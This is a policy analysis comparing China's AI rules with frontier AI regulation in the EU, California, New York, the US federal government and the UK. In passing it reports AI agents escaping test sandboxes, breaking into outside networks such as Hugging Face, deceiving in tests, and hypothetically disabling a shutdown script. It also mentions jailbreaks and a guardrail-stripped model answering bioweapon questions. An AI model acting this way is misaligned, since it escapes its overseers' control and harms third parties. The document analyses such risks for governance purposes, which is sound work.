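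A stricter approach applies when AI is part of a physical product. If a care robot drops a patient, the family can argue under product liability law that the robot was defective. The opinions do not extend product liability to pure AI services, so the family will probably have to prove fault if a chatbot tells the patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine, even though the same model could be inside both. Sacks reports that academics with government links have proposed making AI providers prove that they were not responsible, which would help victims because the provider usually holds the technical records.

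Courts may also order a generative AI provider to suspend its service as far as necessary before a case is over. The person seeking the order must show that a violation of rights such as privacy or reputation is under way or imminent and would cause irreparable harm. Someone whose voice a fraudster has cloned could seek such an order without waiting for a regulator.

The opinions are less clear on open-weight models. A developer that gives away code modules and publicly explains their functions and security risks may avoid liability when someone else misuses them. Greenberg Traurig notes that this protection may not cover model weights. If courts decide that it does, a developer could avoid liability by publishing a warning, even if criminals can easily remove the model's safeguards.

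All of this mainly protects the public's lawful rights, one of the four interests listed in the framework's sentence on the bottom line. Lawsuits compensate people after harm, so they are a poor defence against a disaster that leaves no one able to sue or pay.

#### The October guidelines

The Party's leadership and the State Council issued joint guidelines in October, days after President Trump set up an American task force on AI. According to VOA (2026), they contain 19 measures on research, industry, data and emerging technologies. On AI, they call for wider adoption and for technology monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, so that the technology remains "safe, reliable and controllable".

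The guidelines pass on Xi's earlier requests for such systems to the whole government with the joint authority of the Party and the cabinet, but they leave standards, enforcement and companies' duties to individual agencies. VOA considers the decision about which agencies will run the systems one of the next tests of China's approach.

Emergency response also depends on hearing about emergencies. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment warned that AI incidents in China may go unreported.

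#### The planned AI law

The clearest promise of a general law came on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, told a press conference that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法). Wang also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards for a system's whole life cycle, according to Caixin.

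Wang's promise went further than the justice minister's in March, which was to speed up research on such legislation, but as reported it came without a date. Scholars at Zhejiang University had published their own proposed draft in October, but in early December China still had no national law devoted to AI.

Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* gives more details of Wang's plan. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities. The government would review the rules regularly and change those that no longer fit. Companies would get transition periods, guidance and sandboxes to experiment and correct mistakes. Wang also said China would keep encouraging open AI development until 2030.

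A duty to disclose incidents would probably improve safety the most. If a model escaped a test environment at one company, other developers could look for the same flaw before it caused harm. But the law would have to specify which incidents count, how quickly companies must report them, and whether to tell the public or only the government. A company that had to report only leaks and forbidden content could still keep quiet about a model that disabled its shutdown script.

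The law could also settle what the bottom line means for companies. The generative AI rules of 2023 apply only to services for the public, so a law covering the whole life cycle could also apply to models still in the laboratory. Or legislators could repeat the formula about development and security and leave the difficult choices to the ministries. The NDRC's main job is economic planning, and the transition periods and sandboxes suggest it does not want the law to slow companies down much.

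#### Humanoid robots

On 2 December MIIT said it would seek public comment on a proposal for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Global Times (2026) reports that the standard would limit emotional companionship and stop robots from encouraging dependence. A robot would have to identify itself as a robot the whole time it is on, and users could switch off its emotional mode with one touch. Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier, and all its data would have to be erased before it was scrapped.

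MIIT is acting while the industry is still young. China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and expects to make over 100,000 in the full year. But the ministry is only consulting on whether to develop the standard, and drafters could still weaken it, as the CAC weakened its rule on humans taking over companion chatbot conversations.

Two days earlier, the commerce ministry and customs had announced that from 29 December exporters would need licences for certain legged robots, joints, software and technologies. They gave national security as a reason, because such robots can do military reconnaissance. The controls are hard to reconcile with Chen's complaint about countries that restrict technology in the name of national security, though China presents them as normal practice. Unlike the ethics standard, the controls have a firm starting date.

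#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in the summer of 2026 with about 30 countries, EFE reports. On 4 November the leaders of the legislature's Standing Committee reviewed a draft decision to ratify the organization's founding agreement and sent the draft to the session then under way, according to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026).

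Ratification would commit China to the organisation but would not by itself give Chinese developers new safety duties. Framework 3.0 calls the organisation a platform for joint work, so members could use it to agree on rules for catastrophic risks. Those rules would have a limited effect on frontier AI unless the United States also accepted them.

### The Xi–Trump talks and what they put in writing

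Xi and Trump agreed to open a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026). After their next summit, in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to “super intelligence” dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In October, however, VOA reported that the two sides had announced no detailed agreement on emergency notifications.

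Xi and Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Xi has used that phrase since 2023, so it was not a new concession.

The most specific result was an agreement, reported by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But a later VOA report, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks. Without a written text, it is unclear whether a person must approve each strike or may simply supervise a system that chooses many targets.

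An incident channel needs the same kind of detail. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese power company's network. Washington could call Beijing to explain that nobody ordered the attack, and Chinese engineers could then work with the company to stop it. But Chen's ministry might understandably suspect an American intelligence operation, especially if the agent used one of the models he named. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on who calls, how soon, and what evidence each must share. Each would also worry that the evidence could reveal its own weaknesses.

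## How China's approach compares with frontier AI rules in the EU, the US and the UK

A channel between Beijing and Washington for AI incidents would connect two governments that regulate different things. China's binding rules mostly take effect when a company offers an AI service to the public. The EU and California regulate frontier models mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. The US federal government has stopped or delayed particular releases without publishing its criteria, and the UK tests models with their developers' consent.

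### Frontier AI rules outside China

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the Western laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate other models with similar capabilities as posing that risk. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks including cyberattacks, manipulation, AI that escapes human control, violations of fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

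Providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, and then assess and reduce its risks, according to the European Commission's help desk for the Act. Most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice that spells out how to do this. Signatories to the code's safety chapter decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release, and in most cases let independent evaluators test it. They also promise not to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable.

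The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, and it may be too small to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

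#### California and New York

California's frontier model law, usually called SB 53, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes capability thresholds and the corresponding safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

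SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk with numbers. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, which the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
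- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

TC260's sentence on the security bottom line has no figures comparable to those in SB 53. These figures make SB 53 easier to apply after a disaster than before one, because a developer still has to guess whether a new model could cause that much harm.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly bill analysis.

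New York's governor signed a new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, replacing the version legislators had passed in 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). The new text has the same revenue threshold as California's law and lowers the penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, but the final version dropped third-party audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

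#### The US federal government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mainly about hacking. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

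Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that a White House official, speaking anonymously, said the government had turned to export controls as "a last resort" after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

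The legal basis for the controls is uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raised the question of whether an AI company has exported anything when a user abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. Commerce lifted the controls after private negotiations, so the question was never settled. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

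OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request and got approval for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

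Trump's new AI task force has until about February 2027 to recommend a role for the federal government. According to VOA, it has no regulatory authority of its own.

#### Britain and the companies

Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with their developers' agreement and cannot forbid a release. According to Anthropic, the institute, the US government, private groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. None found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The US Commerce Department then acted on a much narrower jailbreak. Even careful testing can therefore leave open how much failure a government will accept.

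Leading American developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a White House pact that calls for internal oversight, independent assessments and monitoring by company boards. The pact specifies no penalties, according to VOA. SB 53 goes further than the pact by legally requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks.

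### The rules side by side

| | China | EU | California (New York similar from 2027) | US federal government | UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers a duty | Offering a service to the public | Training compute above 10^25, or similar capability | Training compute above 10^26; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Nothing formally; the NSA designates models by hacking ability | Nothing |
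| Which risks count | Content, discrimination, rights and accuracy; weapons and loss of control mainly in voluntary texts | Weapons, loss of control, hacking, manipulation, fundamental rights | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Hacking | Those the institute chooses to test |
| Who tests | Developer; officials can test again | Developer and usually outside evaluators; AI Office can demand access | Developer; outside tests are optional | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | The institute, if the developer agrees |
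| What developers disclose | A report to the CAC and a public filing number | Reports to the AI Office; a public summary of training data | A public framework and summaries of results | Whatever they agree to share | Whatever they agree to share |
| Internal use | Outside filing; ethics review for some projects | Notification during development | Regular confidential summaries for the state | Voluntary | Voluntary |
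| Open-weight models | Release largely unregulated; public services need filing | Covered if they pose systemic risk | Covered | Apparently outside the review | The institute can test them after release |
| After failure | No launch, or correction, suspension and removal | Orders, recall and fines | Fines for breaking the rules; no ban on release | Export controls on one company; requests to delay | No power to act |

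China's filing requirement applies to products offered to the public, even weak ones, but not to powerful ones used only inside a company. A start-up that releases a simple chatbot to the public must complete filing in China, although its model is far below the Western thresholds.

The computing power used to train a model is a better guide to its danger than whether it is released to the public, and a developer can calculate it before training begins. But it is still a crude measure, because a company can train a small model on a larger one's answers and get much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computing power. The American cyber benchmark is better in principle because it measures a dangerous ability directly, but it covers only hacking and its threshold is classified.

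The lists of risks overlap more than the tests do. TC260 covers everything on the EU's list in some form, and adds ideological security, cultural diversity and foreign export controls. According to OhmyNews, Americans worry about technology escaping human control, while China worries about it escaping the order of the state and society. That describes the difference in emphasis between the two countries' texts well, but it doesn't entirely fit Framework 3.0, because TC260 put human survival into its main sentence on the bottom line. Broad lists aren't peculiar to China either, since the EU's includes manipulation and fundamental rights.

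#### Secret tests and public pass marks

China is more transparent than the US in one respect. Anyone can read the Chinese standard for chatbots, with its question banks and 90 percent pass rate. An American developer has to ask the government whether a model will count as "covered", and the public can't find out.

The results, however, are more public in California than in China. A user in California can read a summary of what a large developer found when it looked for catastrophic risks, although the company may remove trade secrets and other sensitive details. A user in China can see a filing number, which confirms that the service passed but gives no scores. The CAC may know a lot about a model that its users and foreign governments don't.

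#### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 deals with internal use most directly. Large developers must assess the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight, and by default they send the state a summary every three months. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how good they are, but a state office hears about a risk before the public can use the model. In China, the ethics committees that became compulsory in 2026 could do similar work, but they belong to the organisations whose projects they review.

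#### What counts as an incident

Californian companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition excludes some of the most worrying events of 2026. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

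Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the intrusion under SB 53, unless the agents had also deceived it in this way. In a similar case, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a test because an outside company had misconfigured the test, and then altered another company's internal systems. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed this on 5 August, nearly four weeks after it had made the model available to the public.

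China's emergency guide for AI has a similar gap because it does not mention loss of control. A better rule would cover any unauthorised entry into an outside system, even if it did no damage. The disclosure duty in the NDRC's plans for an AI law could include such a rule.

### One model released in three cities

Suppose a company that earns the equivalent of €700 million a year has trained a model called Pike using 2 × 10^26 operations. In the company's own tests, Pike broke into 70 of 100 mock corporate networks without human help. The company wants to publish the weights on Monday so that anyone can download them. The outcomes below for this hypothetical case are based on an interpretation of the rules as of December 2026.

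#### Hangzhou

If the company only publishes the weights, it probably doesn't need a filing, because the 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public. If it also offers a chatbot or an API, it needs a filing for that service. Pike could pass every part of the test, since the 31 risks it covers don't include hacking.

The company's ethics committee should have reviewed the project, and experts may have reviewed it again if it counted as high-risk. Framework 3.0 warns about models that make attacks easier and about safeguards that users can remove, but the company is free to disregard it. The rules on AI agents wouldn't stop the download either, because the mandatory standard is still being drafted.

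Chinese officials could still telephone the company on Sunday night, and a company that depends on the CAC for its other products would probably wait, as chatbot developers did in 2023. But officials would first have to know what Pike can do, and no rule clearly requires the company to tell them about the 70 networks.

#### Paris

Pike is far above the EU's threshold, so the company should have notified the Commission before training finished. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The company must evaluate Pike, reduce the danger of cyberattacks and protect the model from theft. If it has signed the code of practice, it must also send the AI Office its report before Monday and postpone the release if it finds the risk unacceptable.

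The company does not need the AI Office's approval for the release, though. If it decides that 70 networks out of 100 is acceptable and the office disagrees, officials have to act quickly. They could order restrictions or a recall, and the maximum fine would be €21 million (3 percent of the company's turnover). A recall on Tuesday would remove the official download page but not the copies people had already made.

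#### San Francisco

The company is a large frontier developer under SB 53. The law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The company must publish its framework and a summary of its risk assessment no later than the release.

The outcome depends mostly on the framework the company wrote for itself. If the company promised never to publish a model that breaks into more than half of the test networks, releasing Pike violates SB 53 and could cost it up to $1 million. If it promised only to warn users, it can publish Pike with a warning.

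The cyberattack clause in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Read literally, it excludes an attack on a hospital in which a criminal directs Pike step by step, even though the harm to the hospital is the same. Pike's ability to work alone would bring it within the clause if the possible damage were large enough.

The US government might not examine Pike, because its review apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy links this exclusion to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. The Commerce Department could try to stop the release with another letter, but the letter would have to arrive before Monday. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once the weights are public, export controls work only at certain chokepoints.

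MacCarthy thinks governments could enforce a ban on dangerous open-weight models better than people assume. Most users download models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both kinds of company. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that weights spread around the world within minutes and that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. Both are partly right. A ban would keep Pike away from most casual criminals, who need an easy download and rented servers, but it wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service, which needs only one copy and has its own servers.

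#### Different details and different borders

Two changes would reduce the company's duties in California without making Pike any less dangerous to a hospital. If the company had trained Pike with 5 × 10^25 operations and got the same result, California's SB 53 would not cover the model, though the EU's duties would still apply. If it had used the original amount of computing but earned only $100 million a year, California would require a basic transparency report without the risk assessments.

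Where a developer is based matters less than it seems, because someone in Paris can download an open-weight model released in Hangzhou. The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign companies that place a model on the EU market, so the Hangzhou company could have obligations under EU law that it doesn't have in China. But the EU would find it much harder to collect a fine from that company than from a French one. The country with the weakest rules on open-weight models therefore affects everyone's safety. Neither China nor the West can solve this problem alone, which is the best argument for cooperation between them.

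### Whether China already has the rules that American AI leaders want

Madeline Carr, who studies global politics and cybersecurity at University College London, argues that China already has much of what American AI leaders are asking for. Her argument is strong on state power, where China has more binding rules than the US federal government. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, and the CAC can keep a generative AI service off the market. Chinese companies must assess their products before launch, and regulators can order changes afterwards.

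The argument is weaker on the details. Anthropic asked for a power to block models within a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". China's process sets clear pass rates but otherwise gives officials wide discretion. Anthropic has also advocated independent monitors inside AI companies, which China hasn't proposed, as the broadcaster CNA notes. China relies instead on developers' duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. The Chinese government also rejected the slowdown that three American executives supported in September 2026.

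American AI leaders mostly want a check on dangerous abilities, and the CAC's test does not include one. So Carr is right about the institutions, but China would have to give them a different job before they could provide that kind of safety.

#### Agreement on risks, disagreement on priorities

Brian Tse's view is that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. The official texts support the first part of this view, since weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear in Framework 3.0, in SB 53 and on the European Commission's list. TC260 describes deception in tests more fully than SB 53 does.

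Governments that recognize the same AI risks can still leave people facing quite different dangers if they rank those risks differently. A state with limited staff has to decide which risks to test for first, and companies spend money on what the regulator checks. China built a detailed test for political answers in 2024 but still had no equivalent for hacking in December 2026.

The Western governments also differ from one another. The US federal order deals with hacking but leaves biological weapons out of its benchmark, while the EU includes both. Britain's specialised testing body lacks the legal powers of the EU's AI Office, which may have too few specialists. Tse's point therefore applies beyond the two countries he compared.

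#### The critics' case

Critics say China controls content more than dangerous capability. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, writes that the Chinese government has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products can output. VOA writes that China can impose nationwide requirements fairly quickly but ties them to its censorship and surveillance system. Scott Singer told Reuters that Chinese work on AI safety is much newer and that the "ecosystem is less mature".

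The critics are right about the binding rules as they stood in December 2026. Their case is less complete than it was a year earlier, because two measures are not mainly about politics. The agent standard will cover actions as well as words, and the companion chatbot rules protect users from emotional harm. The agent standard will be the better test of the critics' view. If the final text requires companies to check whether an agent can escape its sandbox, China will have a binding rule on a dangerous capability, and the US federal government has no such rule.

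The James Madison Institute warns that a White House that vets models before release could use that leverage to influence their output, much as Beijing does. The Center for American Progress, which has quite different politics, has a similar fear and adds that an administration could give one party early access to a powerful model before an election. Beijing hasn't defined its bottom line and Washington hasn't published its framework, so companies in both countries depend on the goodwill of officials. An American company can at least sue the government with a reasonable chance of winning, as Anthropic is trying to do in a separate dispute with the Pentagon.

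The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that China already has burdensome AI rules, so American lawmakers can no longer use Chinese competition as an excuse for inaction. The rules may be aimed at the wrong risks, but complying with them does take Chinese companies time and money.

### Eric Xu's doubt about Chinese models

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave another reason why China worries less about frontier risks. On 17 September 2026 he told reporters in Shanghai that American developers have massive computing power and may see a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. He suggested that Chinese companies might have to move faster until they "could also feel the risks". The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* also reports that he wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its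 dangers.

*'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Oxford researcher agreed with the premise that Chinese laboratories cannot yet see these risks. The premise has some merit, because if a danger appears only above a certain level of ability, the leading developer will meet it first. The most serious escapes of 2026 involved American models, and US companies still had a narrow lead in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*

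The evidence from late 2026 is mostly against Xu, however. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had already found a loophole in a sandbox during a cybersecurity test. MacCarthy notes that it did not break into anyone else's systems, so the case was milder than the American ones, but the behaviour was of the same kind. The Korea Times also mentions a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". At least one leading Chinese developer had therefore noticed the problem without waiting for a stronger model.

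The same column cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks China has got further with self-improving AI than many people in the West realise. They miss it partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. If Qian is right, foreign observers who search Chinese papers for the English terms will underestimate the risk, and a Chinese executive who compares public announcements may do the same.

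Because anyone can modify an open-weight model, a slightly weaker one may well be more dangerous than a stronger model behind a company's filters. Andrew Yoon of the American nonprofit CivAI took a Chinese open-weight model whose guardrails had been removed and asked it how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. According to MacCarthy, it answered. The instructions might not work, and a novice would still need a laboratory.

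Xu also confuses the existence of a risk with a developer's ability to see it. Chinese companies publish safety results for very few of their models, and the national filing test doesn't cover hacking or escape attempts. A company that doesn't test for these behaviors will not "feel" the risk, however strong its models become. Companies could find out more cheaply whether the risk exists by testing their current models than by building more powerful ones.

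Huawei has a commercial interest in the faster route. It is China's main domestic supplier of computing equipment for training advanced models, and it forecasts as many as 900 billion active AI agents by 2035. Xu admitted on the same day that Huawei could not make enough equipment to meet demand in China. That shortage may slow Chinese developers and give regulators time to write tests for dangerous capabilities. The Korea Times suggests that this time may be short, because Chinese systems could be only months behind.
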